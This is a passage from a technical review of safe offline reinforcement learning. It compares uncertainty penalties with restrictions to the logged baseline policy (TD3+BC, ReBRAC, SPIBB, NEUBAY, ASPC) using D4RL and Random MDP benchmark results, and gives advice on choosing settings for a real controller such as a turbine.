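where $n$ is the number of action dimensions and $\bar Q$ is the critic's estimate divided by its average size. The squared distance is a cost that the algorithm trades against value. It is not a hard restriction. Suppose the action has one dimension and $\bar Q$ rises by $g$ per unit. The actor then settles at a distance of $\alpha g/2$ from the average recorded action. If an error makes the slope ten times as steep, the actor moves ten times as far, up to the physical limit of the action.

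Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) show in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* that the imitation term pulls the actor towards the average of the recorded actions. This average can itself be an action that was never tried. If the old controller fully opened a valve half the time and closed it the other half, the imitation term favours leaving it half open.

ReBRAC adds a second imitation term, in the critic's target, and weights the two terms separately. It also uses deeper networks and larger batches, and its developers tuned the settings separately for each dataset. Both TD3+BC and ReBRAC use the lower of two critics' estimates in the target, which is a mild ensemble penalty.

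These benchmarks only indirectly test whether it is safer to penalise uncertain action values or restrict the policy. They mostly compare a penalty for uncertainty with a penalty for distance from the data, and the methods also differ in other ways.

### Four methods on the same logs

Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, rewrote many offline methods in a consistent style to reduce the effect of programming differences. They checked the new code on D4RL logs from three simulated robots that earn rewards for moving forward. "Expert" logs come from a fully trained policy and "medium" logs from a half-trained one. "Medium-replay" logs contain the varied experience the half-trained policy gathered while learning.

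The table gives the mean and standard deviation of scores over five seeds. A random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. The baseline is the plain imitation column, which shows roughly what copying the logged behaviour would achieve.

| Log | Plain imitation | SAC-N | EDAC | TD3+BC | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 37.3 ± 2.0 | 57.4 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 1.0 | 44.8 ± 0.5 | 49.1 ± 0.8 |
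| Hopper, medium-replay | 25.0 ± 5.3 | 101.9 ± 0.4 | 101.2 ± 0.4 | 51.1 ± 24.0 | 84.4 ± 26.8 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 23.8 ± 11.3 | 82.3 ± 1.6 | 86.9 ± 1.5 | 78.4 ± 4.0 | 82.7 ± 5.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.5 ± 0.2 | 65.2 ± 1.4 | 52.2 ± 28.0 | 48.6 ± 0.3 | 65.6 ± 1.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 55.7 ± 4.8 | 75.2 ± 36.0 | 100.8 ± 1.7 | 62.3 ± 4.9 | 101.8 ± 0.8 |
| Walker2d, medium | 63.8 ± 9.8 | 87.9 ± 0.6 | 75.1 ± 40.9 | 84.5 ± 0.7 | 84.3 ± 2.3 |
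| HalfCheetah, expert | 93.0 ± 0.4 | 98.8 ± 2.8 | 2.3 ± 0.0 | 98.0 ± 0.8 | 106.3 ± 0.9 |
| Hopper, expert | 109.5 ± 3.3 | 93.8 ± 12.2 | 4.9 ± 0.2 | 109.4 ± 3.1 | 108.2 ± 4.3 |
| Walker2d, expert | 108.5 ± 0.2 | 3.2 ± 2.2 | 79.0 ± 45.3 | 110.3 ± 0.3 | 112.4 ± 0.1 |
| Average score, all 15 logs | 52.5 | 69.9 | 61.7 | 67.8 | 77.4 |
| Average spread, all 15 logs | 3.9 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 3.6 | 5.1 |

The averages include six more logs, three random and three that mix medium and expert data. ReBRAC has the highest average score, and TD3+BC has the smallest average spread. The two ensemble penalties do best on the varied medium-replay logs, but in three cases on expert logs they score more than 90 points below plain imitation. TD3+BC and ReBRAC never score more than 1.3 points below imitation across the 15 logs.

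The collapses matter most for someone who already has a good controller, because such a controller would produce an expert log. The settings may partly explain them, since the runs were meant to check new code, not to compare tuned methods. But Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana (2025), in *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also saw collapses with TD3-N, another penalty method that uses the lowest of several critics' estimates. With ten critics, it scored 5.3 on the Hopper expert log and 26.7 on the Walker2d expert log. They found that on narrow data the critics were overconfident and agreed too much about actions outside the log.

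Jackson and colleagues also tested ten methods on nine logs, including some from tasks with a robot hand, a kitchen and mazes. No method did well on all of them. MOPO, which penalises disagreement among models of the environment, and two other model-based methods did not beat plain imitation on any task other than locomotion. Their developers had tested them only on locomotion.

### Instability between seeds and checkpoints

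The standard deviation exceeds 10 points in nine of the 30 results for SAC-N and EDAC across the 15 logs, and in three of the 30 for TD3+BC and ReBRAC. But a method with a small spread can still be unsafe. All five EDAC seeds failed on the HalfCheetah expert log, with a score of 2.3 ± 0.0.

The mean and standard deviation also don't show how scores varied from seed to seed. SAC-N's 75.2 ± 36.0 on the Hopper medium log could come from four seeds near 91 and one near 11, or from three near 101 and two near 36. The chance of deploying a bad policy would be twice as high in the second case.

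A few trial episodes may not reveal a bad policy. Jackson and colleagues trained many ReBRAC policies on the Hopper medium dataset. Some of these, which they call "distractor policies", scored lower on average than the best policies but had a higher-scoring best episode. When they simulated trying each policy for one episode, the chance of preferring a distractor rose with the number of policies tried.

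There is less evidence on how much performance changes between checkpoints, the versions of a network saved during training. Choi and colleagues, Neggatu and colleagues, and Ni and colleagues report offline scores from the end of training, so their results don't show whether stopping a little earlier would have produced a much better or worse policy. An engineer who cannot test checkpoints on the real system wouldn't know this either.

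### Fewer critics with an imitation term

Beeson and Montana combine the two approaches in TD3-BC-N and SAC-BC-N, which use the lowest value from an ensemble of critics and add an imitation term to the actor's objective. They found that with an unconstrained actor, the critics' estimates for unfamiliar actions differ relatively little, so only a very large ensemble produces a low enough minimum. The imitation term limits how often such actions come up in training. The estimates for them then differ more, and the differences grow with distance from the data.

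Increasing the disagreement between critics saves computation because fewer critics are needed for the same penalty. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, ten critics give the same penalty as a hundred when they disagree about 1.6 times as much.

Neggatu and colleagues report scores for TD3-BC-N and for TD3-N, which has the ensemble penalty but no imitation term. Both methods use ten critics.

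| Log | TD3-N | TD3-BC-N |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 62.1 | 54.7 |
| Walker2d, medium | 101.3 | 91.9 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 61.5 | 112.3 |
| Hopper, expert | 5.3 | 112.2 |
| Walker2d, expert | 26.7 | 113.2 |
| Average of 12 locomotion logs | 74.7 | 96.4 |

Adding the imitation term lowers scores by up to about ten points on logs where the penalty works alone, but prevents the collapses on narrow logs. On six AntMaze logs, where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze, TD3-N scored between 0 and 38 and TD3-BC-N between 71 and 91. The mean recovered, but the comparison gives no spread for TD3-BC-N, so it does not show whether scores also varied less between seeds.

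### Switching between two finished policies

Neggatu and colleagues add the second safeguard only after training. They train TD3-N and an imitation policy separately. At every step of deployment, each policy proposes an action, $a_{\rm RL}$ and $a_{\rm BC}$. The system takes TD3-N's action only if

$$Q_{\rm med}(s,a_{\rm RL})-f\,\sigma_Q(s,a_{\rm RL})\;\ge\;Q_{\rm med}(s,a_{\rm BC}),$$

where $Q_{\rm med}$ is the critics' median estimate and $\sigma_Q$ their disagreement. The factor $f$ is larger when the returns in the log vary little, because a log with similar returns probably covers a narrow range of behaviour.

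The uncertainty penalty applies only when the policy departs from the imitated behaviour. If $f$ were very large, the method would therefore return the imitation policy whenever the critics disagreed at all, much as relative pessimism falls back on the baseline. But Neggatu and colleagues cap $f$, so a large enough estimated gain can still outweigh the penalty.

Each score covers five seeds, with ten episodes per seed. Compared with TD3-N alone, switching narrowed the 95% confidence interval on 10 of the 12 locomotion logs. On the Walker2d expert log, it raised the score from 26.7 ± 13.3 to 105.4 ± 7.8. On the Hopper expert log, the score rose from 5.3 ± 4.7 to 37.8 ± 34.1, with a wider spread because some runs did much better. The imitation policy, which served as the fallback, scored a nearly perfect 110.6 on that log by itself, but the system switched away from it because the critics were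 overconfident.

In the two largest mazes, both policies scored zero on their own, but switching between them gave scores of 41 and 49.7. Returning to safe behaviour can't fully explain this improvement, since neither policy could reach the goal alone.

### Planning for the worst model

In *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026) train an ensemble of environment models and use whichever model gives the lowest target in each value update. Where the models disagree, the lowest target is well below the average, so using it works like an uncertainty penalty without a separate penalty constant.

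The method also penalises the KL divergence between the new policy and a reference policy, which is a recent version of the learned policy, not the baseline. Because the reference moves as training continues, the penalty slows each change but doesn't limit how far the policy can end up from the logged behaviour.

Over four seeds on 18 locomotion logs, the method averaged 89.1, slightly above the 88.2 of PMDB, the next best method. When Lin and colleagues replaced the worst model with one chosen at random, the score fell on every log, by 1.2% to 71.9%, and the standard deviation grew by a factor of 1.4 to 33.7. The largest factor is less dramatic than it sounds, because the standard deviation rose from only 0.3 to about 10 points. With so few seeds, the standard deviation could double or triple on one log by chance, but an increase on all 18 is hard to attribute to chance.

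This is good evidence that planning for the worst model reduced the spread. Lin and colleagues did not test the method without the KL term, so the term's contribution is unknown.

### Long simulations without a penalty

Ni and colleagues, who used their two-action example to argue that caution can prevent a policy from discovering better actions, also built NEUBAY, a method for continuous control. NEUBAY trains 100 models of the environment, picks one at random for each simulated episode, and trains a policy with a memory to do well on average across them. The memory lets the policy identify after deployment which model fits best. NEUBAY does not subtract an uncertainty penalty or keep the policy near the recorded actions.

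NEUBAY controls overestimated values by simulating for many steps. After $H$ simulated steps, the critic's estimate of the remaining return enters the target with weight $\gamma^H$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this weight falls from 0.95 after five steps to 0.08 after 256, so in long simulations the target depends mostly on simulated rewards, which Ni and colleagues found less biased than the critic. NEUBAY uses uncertainty only to decide when to stop simulating. To keep the simulation believable, it stops when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the log. A stricter cut-off, at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the log, shortened simulations and reduced the average locomotion score from 80.1 to 22.5 because the critic again overestimated values.

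Over six seeds, NEUBAY's 80.1 on 12 locomotion logs came close to the 83.6 of the best cautious method. In the mazes it managed 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best cautious model-based method. Ni and colleagues sorted all 33 of their logs by quality and coverage:

| Type of log | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|
| Low quality | 5 of 11 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 5 of 7 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 3 of 15 |

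High average scores sometimes came with a large spread. On the Walker2d medium log, NEUBAY scored 106.4 ± 23.0, while the best earlier method scored 95.5 ± 0.4. An engineer who can deploy only one policy might well prefer the earlier method because its spread is smaller.

Adding an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY gave mixed results. A small penalty left the locomotion average almost unchanged, while a strong one cut it to 57.4. A suitable penalty raised the score on the Hopper medium dataset from 54.2 to 105.8, but every penalty Ni and colleagues tried in the mazes lowered performance. They suggest bringing penalties back where safety is critical. Their results suggest that caution doesn't always improve the average score, but give no reason to abandon it when bad runs could do serious harm.

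### One large step or several small ones

A single imitation term ties the actor directly to the recorded actions, which can block useful changes. Choi and colleagues tested whether several smaller steps work better, where a step is one move away from a reference policy. They train a chain of up to four actors. The first stays near the recorded actions, each later one stays near the actor before it, and only the last is deployed. A total step size $T$, equal to $\alpha/2$ in TD3+BC, sets how far the whole chain may go, so with four actors each gets a step of $T/4$. TD3+BC takes only one such step, but it is still an iterative method because the critic keeps training throughout.

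They ran 18 values of $T$ on nine locomotion logs with four seeds each. These are the mean scores:

| Total step size | One step (TD3+BC) | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| Above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

For step sizes above 1.5, the mean over seeds fell below 20 in 53.7% of log and step-size combinations with one step and in 25.0% with four. The four-step chain therefore tolerates a poorly chosen step size much better, which helps when it cannot be tuned on the real system.

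The advantage is smaller when the strength is well chosen. Choi and colleagues picked the best $T$ on two of the robots and applied it to the third. Four steps then averaged 78.4, compared with 74.8 for one step, but scored 8.9 points lower on HalfCheetah. In another experiment, with a different critic and randomised actors, scores collapsed with longer chains on two expert logs where a single step still did well.

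The moving reference is probably not the main reason for the gain. When Choi and colleagues tied all the later actors to the first one instead, the average hardly changed, although the moving reference was about 25 points better on one log and 33 points worse on another. The gain may instead come from the first actor, which supplies the next actions for the critic's targets and stays closer to the data because it takes a smaller step. Deep-SPIBB also worked best with a small budget in training and a larger one at deployment. In both cases, the final policy seems able to move further from the data when the values are learned from a policy that stays closer to it.

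### What these benchmarks cannot show about the worst runs

With five seeds, the chance of seeing at least one outcome from the worst 1% is about 5%. Adding seeds would only partly help, because every run would still use the same logs. Scholl and colleagues drew a new log for every run, so their worst runs included unlucky logs. The spread across benchmark seeds doesn't measure that risk, so a method could look stable and still fail on another log from the same controller.

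Tuning can also hide bad runs, as in the comparisons on small problems. Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings for each log by testing policies in the true environment, which they describe as common practice.

Computing time is no longer a good reason to avoid a proper test. With Jackson and colleagues' code, one training run on a single graphics card takes about three minutes for TD3+BC and eight for SAC-N. A thousand runs, each on a newly drawn log, would take a little over two days for TD3+BC and between five and six for SAC-N.

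## Checking the baseline and setting the strength

Fast code makes it easy to repeat an experiment in a simulator, but an engineer with one log from a real turbine has no simulator. Before training, the engineer has to decide whether the baseline is worth staying close to, and how strong to make the penalty or the restriction. Either decision can change which of the two works better.

### When the baseline is weak

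The restrictions' good results on Random MDPs came from tests with a strong baseline. Laroche and colleagues also tested a weak baseline, a tenth of the way from a uniformly random policy to the optimal one. With this baseline, Basic RL and RaMDP had the best mean performance and were the safest. The two SPIBB methods changed the policy too little when the logs were small, but caught up as the logs grew.

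Two things probably explain this. The weak baseline chooses almost at random, so the log contains a fair number of trials of every action and fewer of the rare pairs that mislead Basic RL. The weak baseline is also much easier to match. On the normalised scale, a uniformly random policy scores −9 against the strong baseline but only −0.11 against the weak one, so even a run that produces a very poor policy can look almost safe.

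Across nine baselines of different strengths, RaMDP was unsafe as measured by 1%-CVaR when the baseline was strong or the log was small, whereas Π≤b-SPIBB was safe throughout. Restricting the policy is therefore the safer choice when the strength of the baseline is unknown. If the baseline turns out to be weak, the restriction mostly means missing some improvement, but relying on a penalty when the baseline is strong can produce a policy much worse than the baseline.

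The performance of neural-network methods also depends on the quality of the recorded behaviour. Blondé, Kalousis and Marchand-Maillet (2021), in *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, re-implemented a range of offline methods and gave each the same computing time on logs from random to expert quality. No method did best on both random and expert logs. Blondé and colleagues attribute this to how strongly each method assumes that the recorded behaviour is optimal. Plain imitation, which fully assumes this, did best on expert logs and fell behind as the logs got worse.

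If the baseline produced the log, the average return of the logged episodes is a direct estimate of the baseline's performance. For example, if 100 episodes have an average return of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.02. In these experiments, "strong" and "weak" describe how close a baseline is to the optimum, which can't be determined from the log alone. The engineer has to judge that from other information, such as a physical limit on efficiency or the results of similar plants.

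Noise in the environment also affects how much SPIBB-DQN can improve on the baseline. Laroche and colleagues kept the same helicopter baseline and varied the noise in the task. The baseline's performance rose quickly as the noise fell, which left SPIBB-DQN less to improve. With a lot of noise, no policy could aim well at the target, but SPIBB-DQN still improved safely on the baseline.

### When another policy produced the log

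The safety proof for Πb-SPIBB assumes that the baseline produced the log. Laroche and colleagues tested how much this matters by repeating their grid experiment with logs from a uniformly random policy, while SPIBB still fell back on the original baseline. Both SPIBB methods clearly beat their competitors in the worst runs with a threshold of 20, but they were not completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and at most 20 trajectories.

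The change made basic RL safe with 100 or more trajectories, and RaMDP no longer improved on it. Random behaviour covers the actions more evenly, and it probably takes longer to reach the goal, so each trajectory contains more data.

A milder form of this problem can arise if the log comes from an earlier version of the controller. The old records are still good evidence about how the turbine responds, but the baseline probabilities should come from the current controller. A higher threshold would also be sensible because the proof no longer applies.

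### Estimating an unknown baseline

Sometimes nobody can write down the baseline's probabilities, for example because human operators made the decisions. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes deal with this case in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*. They estimate the probabilities from frequencies in the log,

$$\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)=\frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)},$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state. If the log contains no visit to a state, they give every action there the same probability. This last rule has a risk. In an unfamiliar state a real operator would probably do something sensible, but a SPIBB policy that copies the estimate would act at random.

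Their theorem applies to any method that, given the true baseline, returns a policy at most $\zeta$ worse with probability at least $1-\delta$. With the estimated baseline, the permitted loss grows to

$$\zeta+\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3\,|S|\,|A|+4\log(1/\delta')}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of trajectories, and the probability falls to $1-\delta-2\delta'$. The proof splits the loss into the gap between the new policy and the estimated baseline, and the gap between the estimated baseline and the true one. A stricter threshold reduces only the first gap. The second depends on the number of trajectories and not on the number of steps, because later steps in a trajectory depend on earlier ones. A million steps from three long runs are still only three trajectories.

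On Random MDPs with 2,000 trajectories and $\delta'=0.025$, the added term is about 15.7. No return in these MDPs can exceed 1, so the experiments are more informative than the theorem.

In 250,000 runs on Random MDPs with the strong baseline, both Πb-SPIBB and Approx-Soft-SPIBB performed slightly better on average with the estimated baseline than with the true one. Simão and colleagues suggest that, by chance, the estimated baseline takes the best action more often than the true one in some states and less often in others, and that the new policy can move towards the states where it does so more often and avoid the others. In the worst runs with small logs, however, Πb-SPIBB performed about as badly as the estimated baseline it copied.

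The cost was clearer on the helicopter task, where they drew 1,000 logs of each size. They tried two estimates, one from pseudo-counts and one from a neural network that predicts the recorded action. The 1%-quantile in the table is the score that 1% of runs fall below. (The 1%-CVaR would be lower still.)

| Policy | Mean, 3,000 steps | 1%-quantile, 3,000 steps | Mean, 10,000 steps | 1%-quantile, 10,000 steps |
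|---|---|---|---|---|
| True baseline | 2.27 | 2.18 | 2.27 | 2.18 |
| Network's copy of the baseline | 1.47 | 0.75 | 1.88 | 1.34 |
| Soft-SPIBB, true baseline | 2.99 | 2.31 | 3.54 | 2.82 |
| Soft-SPIBB, network's copy | 2.48 | 1.71 | 3.30 | 2.47 |
| Soft-SPIBB, pseudo-count copy | 2.66 | 1.51 | 3.45 | 2.09 |
| Πb-SPIBB, true baseline | 2.85 | 1.90 | 3.34 | 2.39 |
| Πb-SPIBB, network's copy | 2.29 | 1.43 | 2.97 | 2.15 |
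| RaMDP | 0.37 | −0.99 | 3.16 | 0.23 |

With 10,000 steps, Soft-SPIBB lost little by using an estimate of the baseline. With 3,000 steps, its mean stayed above the baseline, but its 1%-quantile fell well below it. Its mean was higher with the pseudo-count estimate, but its 1%-quantile was higher with the network's estimate, so someone who cares about safety would choose the network here.

The theorem also assumes that one policy produced all the trajectories. Suppose one operator always opens a valve slowly and then raises the load, while another always opens it quickly and then waits. A baseline estimated from the frequencies in their combined log would sometimes open the valve quickly and then raise the load, which neither operator ever did. If the log records who was on duty, it would be better to estimate a separate baseline for each operator or include the operator in the state.

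### A restriction keeps the baseline's faults

Suppose the log contains 12 visits to a state. In four of them the baseline chose a setting that led to a costly shutdown, and in the other eight it chose a setting that caused no trouble. With $N_\wedge=10$, both settings are in the bootstrapped set, so Πb-SPIBB and Π≤b-SPIBB keep choosing the bad one a third of the time. Penalising uncertain values would rule out the bad setting, because it has the lower estimated value and the larger penalty.

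More data would remove this restriction, but it would not remove a distance penalty that ignores visit counts. Blondé and colleagues point out that a poor recorded policy can be so far from the optimal policy that a learned policy kept near the data never reaches the optimum.

More data also won't help if the reward does not measure the harm. If the old controller slowly damages the turbine blades and the reward includes only emissions and vibration, neither safeguard will steer the new policy away from that damage. The restriction will probably preserve more of it, because it copies more of the old behaviour, but the penalty may well favour the damaging action too, because that action has the most data.

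So the baseline needs to be repaired before training starts, for example by removing unsafe actions, as Galesloot and colleagues do. After the repair, the baseline no longer matches the policy that produced the log in the affected states, so those states need the same caution as a log from another policy.

### How narrow the useful range can be

Laroche and colleagues tried 21 values of RaMDP's penalty constant $\kappa$ on the five-by-five grid, from 0.0001 to 100. RaMDP behaved almost like Basic RL at 0.002 and below, and stayed away from the goal at 0.004 and above. Only 0.003 worked well, and even that value was not safe with very small logs.

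The number is not worth copying, because the published formula does not explain this behaviour on either the grid or Random MDPs. But changing the penalty's strength by a third in either direction can make a good penalty useless, and that warning applies more generally.

A range of settings can also miss the useful values. On the helicopter task, where the rewards are larger, Laroche and colleagues tried $\kappa$ only up to 0.1, and RaMDP failed. Simão and colleagues used $\kappa=1$ on the same task with the same log size, and RaMDP's mean was 3.16, well above the baseline's 2.27. The two studies may differ in other ways, such as how they scaled the pseudo-counts, but the earlier failure now looks mostly like the result of too weak a penalty. Even at $\kappa=1$, though, RaMDP's worst runs were much worse than those of Πb-SPIBB with the true baseline, with a 1%-quantile of 0.23 compared with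 2.39.

Restrictions seem easier to set. On the grid, Laroche and colleagues found that a threshold of 20 made both SPIBB methods safe and still let them come close to the optimum with large logs. Simão and colleagues report stable performance over a wide range of settings, especially for Soft-SPIBB.

Scholl and colleagues, however, call Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB very sensitive to its budget $\epsilon$. They tested far smaller budgets on Wet Chicken, with a million steps and a baseline value of 29.5. Halving $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.005 lowered the 1%-CVaR from 32.1 to 30.9, which cut the gain over the baseline roughly in half. This is unsurprising, since a budget this small limits nearly every change. The two findings are compatible, and in both cases a stricter budget reduces the improvement without making the policy worse than the baseline.

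Blondé and colleagues report that, for neural methods, the settings that control closeness to the data affect performance the most. They call a method "stiff" in a setting if small changes to that setting cause large swings in performance that don't follow a steady trend. RaMDP on the grid is stiff in $\kappa$ by that definition.

It is easy to overlook the initial value that a program gives untried state-action pairs before computing action values. Laroche and colleagues tried the highest possible value for Basic RL and got awful results, because the policy favoured untried actions. They used the lowest possible value in all their published results.

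### What changes from one problem to the next

Scholl and colleagues searched for the best setting of every method on two benchmarks:

| Method | Setting | Random MDPs | Wet Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaMDP | $\kappa$ | 0.05 | 2 |
| DUIPI | $\xi$ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| R-MIN | $N_\wedge$ | 3 | 3 |
| Πb-SPIBB and Π≤b-SPIBB | $N_\wedge$ | 10 | 7 |
| Approx- and Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | $\epsilon$ | 2 | 1 |
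| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | $\epsilon$ | 1 | 0.5 |

RaMDP's constant $\kappa$ is in units of reward, so its fortyfold change can't be compared directly with the smaller changes in the other settings. If an engineer starts recording rewards in cents instead of euros, every action value becomes 100 times as large, and $\kappa$ has to be 100 times as large to give the same policy. The other settings in the table need no such adjustment, because DUIPI's $\xi$ multiplies a standard deviation that grows with the rewards, the thresholds are numbers of trials, and $\epsilon$ limits changes in probability.

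The two benchmarks have very different reward scales. Random MDPs give a single reward of 1 at a goal, while Wet Chicken gives up to 4 at every step, and its optimal policy earns 43.1. From Random MDPs to Wet Chicken, $\kappa$ rises from 5% to 50% of the largest single reward, but it hardly changes as a share of the optimal return, going from somewhere between 5% and 8% to about 5%. Reward scale therefore explains at least a factor of four of the change in $\kappa$, and perhaps nearly all of it. Anyone reusing a published $\kappa$ should first express it as a share of a typical return, and even then treat it as a rough guess.

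The other changes don't follow a simple rule. On Wet Chicken, DUIPI needed a stronger penalty and Soft-SPIBB needed a smaller budget, which made it stricter, but SPIBB used lower hard thresholds, which made it looser.

The budget $\epsilon$ is easier to judge as a number of trials. On Random MDPs, switching completely between two equally tried actions takes 12 trials of each at $\epsilon=2$, 48 at $\epsilon=1$ and 192 at $\epsilon=0.5$. An engineer choosing $\epsilon=1$ can then ask whether 48 trials are enough to trust a valve setting.

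### Choosing a setting without the real environment

Scholl and colleagues evaluated every candidate setting in the true environment. On a turbine, this would mean running every candidate policy, including the catastrophic ones.

The estimated model can't replace the true environment for choosing the strength of the penalty or restriction. Basic RL has the highest estimated performance by definition, so choosing the setting with the best estimated performance will always lead to no penalty or the loosest restriction.

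Off-policy evaluation uses data from one policy to estimate how another would perform. Using a held-out part of the log keeps the estimate from reusing the errors that shaped the new policy. Importance sampling, the technique behind HCPI, works well when episodes are short and the new policy differs little from the baseline. For example, if the new policy always takes an action that the baseline takes 80% of the time at each of three steps, and otherwise follows the baseline, about 510 of 1,000 recorded trajectories match its choices at those steps. With 20 such steps, only about 12 do.

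Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that the amount of data needed for safe improvement by importance sampling grows exponentially with episode length. They also tried three versions of the estimator on the grid, which performed about equally. A restricted policy is often easier to check this way than a penalised one, because it usually differs from the baseline in fewer states.

Comparing many settings brings back the optimizer's curse, which is why HCPI originally tested a single candidate. Laroche and colleagues used a version that evaluates 11 mixtures of the new policy and the baseline and returns the one with the highest lower bound, so the stated confidence no longer holds exactly. An engineer who wants 95% confidence over ten candidates can test each at 99.5%, but each test then requires more data.

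Off-policy evaluation also can't measure the 1%-CVaR across logs, because it estimates one policy's performance from one log. If that log is unrepresentative, the part held out for evaluation may be unrepresentative too.

The engineer can use the estimated model to detect one kind of mistake, a penalty that is too strong. Such a penalty produces a policy that performs badly on the model even without the deductions. On the grid, a policy that never heads for the goal earns almost nothing in the estimated model, while the baseline earns about 0.4. In the three-action example, the penalised policy at $c=12$ takes the usual action, which has an estimated value of 10.0. This is below the baseline's 10.125, so the engineer can reject that setting without trying it.

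The same check does not catch a penalty that is too weak. At $c=5$, the policy takes the rare action, which looks like a large improvement because of its lucky estimate of 13.0 but is worth only 6.0. This suggests raising the penalty until the policy's estimated performance drops below the baseline's, then returning to the previous value. On the grid, this rule would probably have chosen $\kappa=0.003$. In the example, it gives a $c$ just below 9.5, and the policy selects the best action.

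But the rule can fail. If the estimate for the occasional action is 10.3, no penalty strength selects that action, and the strongest setting that passes selects the rare one. The engineer can catch this by checking the visit counts, which show that the whole change depends on five trials. If no setting passes both checks, the engineer should keep the baseline or try a restriction.

### Letting the algorithm adjust the strength

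In *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) propose ASPC, a method that avoids choosing the strength by hand. It builds on TD3+BC but learns $\alpha$, the weight on estimated value relative to imitation, during training. ASPC updates the policy as usual, measures how the update changed the policy's estimated value and its distance from the recorded actions, and adjusts $\alpha$ accordingly. The adjustment penalises values of $\alpha$ that cause abrupt changes in either quantity.

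$\alpha$ started at 2.5, then settled near 0.1 on narrow expert data from a robot hand and rose above 10 in mazes, where the logs contain many poor trajectories. The best weight can therefore differ by a factor of 100 between logs. On the locomotion tasks, $\alpha$ was lower for better logs, so the policy stayed closer to the logged behaviour when that behaviour was better, even though the algorithm had no labels for log quality.

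Tan and colleagues compared four ways of setting $\alpha$ on 39 logs, with the same networks throughout:

| How $\alpha$ was set | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2.5 | 57.0 |
| Moved in a straight line from 2.5 to ASPC's final value | 66.7 |
| Fixed at ASPC's final value | 71.8 |
| Adjusted by ASPC | 77.9 |

Most of the gain came from finding a better strength for each log, and the rest from changing it during training. ASPC used one configuration for every log, whereas ReBRAC's developers tuned it for each log. ASPC scored slightly higher than ReBRAC on the locomotion logs (82.1 compared with 81.2) and slightly lower on the AntMaze tasks (74.5 compared with 76.8).

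ASPC can also adjust the strength of a value penalty. When Tan and colleagues applied it to CQL, the average score on nine locomotion logs rose from 75.7 to 81.6.

ASPC evaluates each change using only the critic's estimates, which is an important weakness for safety because there is no independent evidence that the change is good. With the original TD3+BC critic, the estimates became unstable while $\alpha$ was changing, and training often failed catastrophically. A deeper critic that rescales the outputs of each layer prevented this on the benchmarks. The supporting theorem shows that an idealised update doesn't make the policy worse than the previous one, but the actual algorithm only encourages the condition that the theorem requires. The scores are averages over only four seeds. ASPC can save an engineer from having to search for $\alpha$, but the resulting policy still needs the same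 checks as any other.

### A procedure for a single log

The following steps combine these checks for a problem with countable states. They are precautions and don't amount to a guarantee.

1. **Inspect the counts.** For each state, list how often the log contains each action. Then work out what share of the recorded decisions happened in states where at least two actions exceed the threshold. If the share is close to zero, Πb-SPIBB will return almost exactly the baseline, and collecting more data is a better use of time than training.
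2. **Check the baseline.** Compute its average return and read through its worst episodes. Find out whether one policy produced the whole log, and whether the reward measures every harm that matters. Repair known faults before training.
3. **Choose a conservative setting.** For SPIBB, a threshold of 20 is a more cautious start than the 7 or 10 that did best in simulators. For a penalty, start from a share of the typical return, raise it until the policy's ordinary estimated performance falls below the baseline's, and step back.
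4. **Retrain on resampled logs.** Draw whole trajectories at random from the log, with repetition, until the new log has as many as the original. Train on it, and compute the policy's performance on the model estimated from the complete log. Do this 1,000 times and compare the mean and the worst ten runs with the baseline on the same model.
5. **Test the final policy once** on trajectories set aside before the first step, if there are enough of them.

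Resampling shows how much the policy depends on a few trajectories, but it can't correct an estimate that is too high by chance. In the three-action example, more than 99% of resampled logs would contain at least one of the five trials of the rare action, and their average would usually be close to 13. Basic RL would therefore keep choosing the rare action and appear stable. Only new trials of that action could show that it is worth 6.0.

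These signs suggest that a setting is wrong:

| Sign | Likely problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The policy relies on actions with only a few trials | Too weak | Raise the penalty or the threshold, or reduce the budget |
| Its estimated performance is far above the best returns in the log | Too weak | Find the state-action pairs behind the gain and check their counts |
| Resampled logs lead to very different policies, some far below the baseline | Too weak | Strengthen the setting and retrain |
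| A penalised policy keeps to familiar states and collects little reward | Too strong | Lower the penalty |
| A restricted policy matches the baseline almost everywhere | Too strong, or too little data | Loosen it only where the counts justify it, or keep the baseline |

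## What each method can guarantee, and how much data it takes

Checks on a single log can expose a poor setting, but guaranteeing a limit on how far the new policy may fall below the baseline requires a theorem. Of the nine algorithms that Scholl and colleagues compared, Πb-SPIBB and Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB have a safety theorem, and DUIPI has an approximate one. All three need a great deal of data before the limit is useful.

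### The theorem for Πb-SPIBB

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, Πb-SPIBB returns a policy that falls short of the baseline by at most

$$\zeta=\sqrt{\frac{2L}{N_\wedge}}\cdot\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;-\;\big[\hat\rho(\pi)-\hat\rho(\pi_b)\big].$$

Here $\hat\rho$ is performance on the estimated model, and $L$ stands for $\log\big(2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}/\delta\big)$. The part before the minus sign is the most that errors in the model can cost:

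- $\sqrt{2L/N_\wedge}$ limits the error in the estimated transition probabilities of any pair above the threshold.
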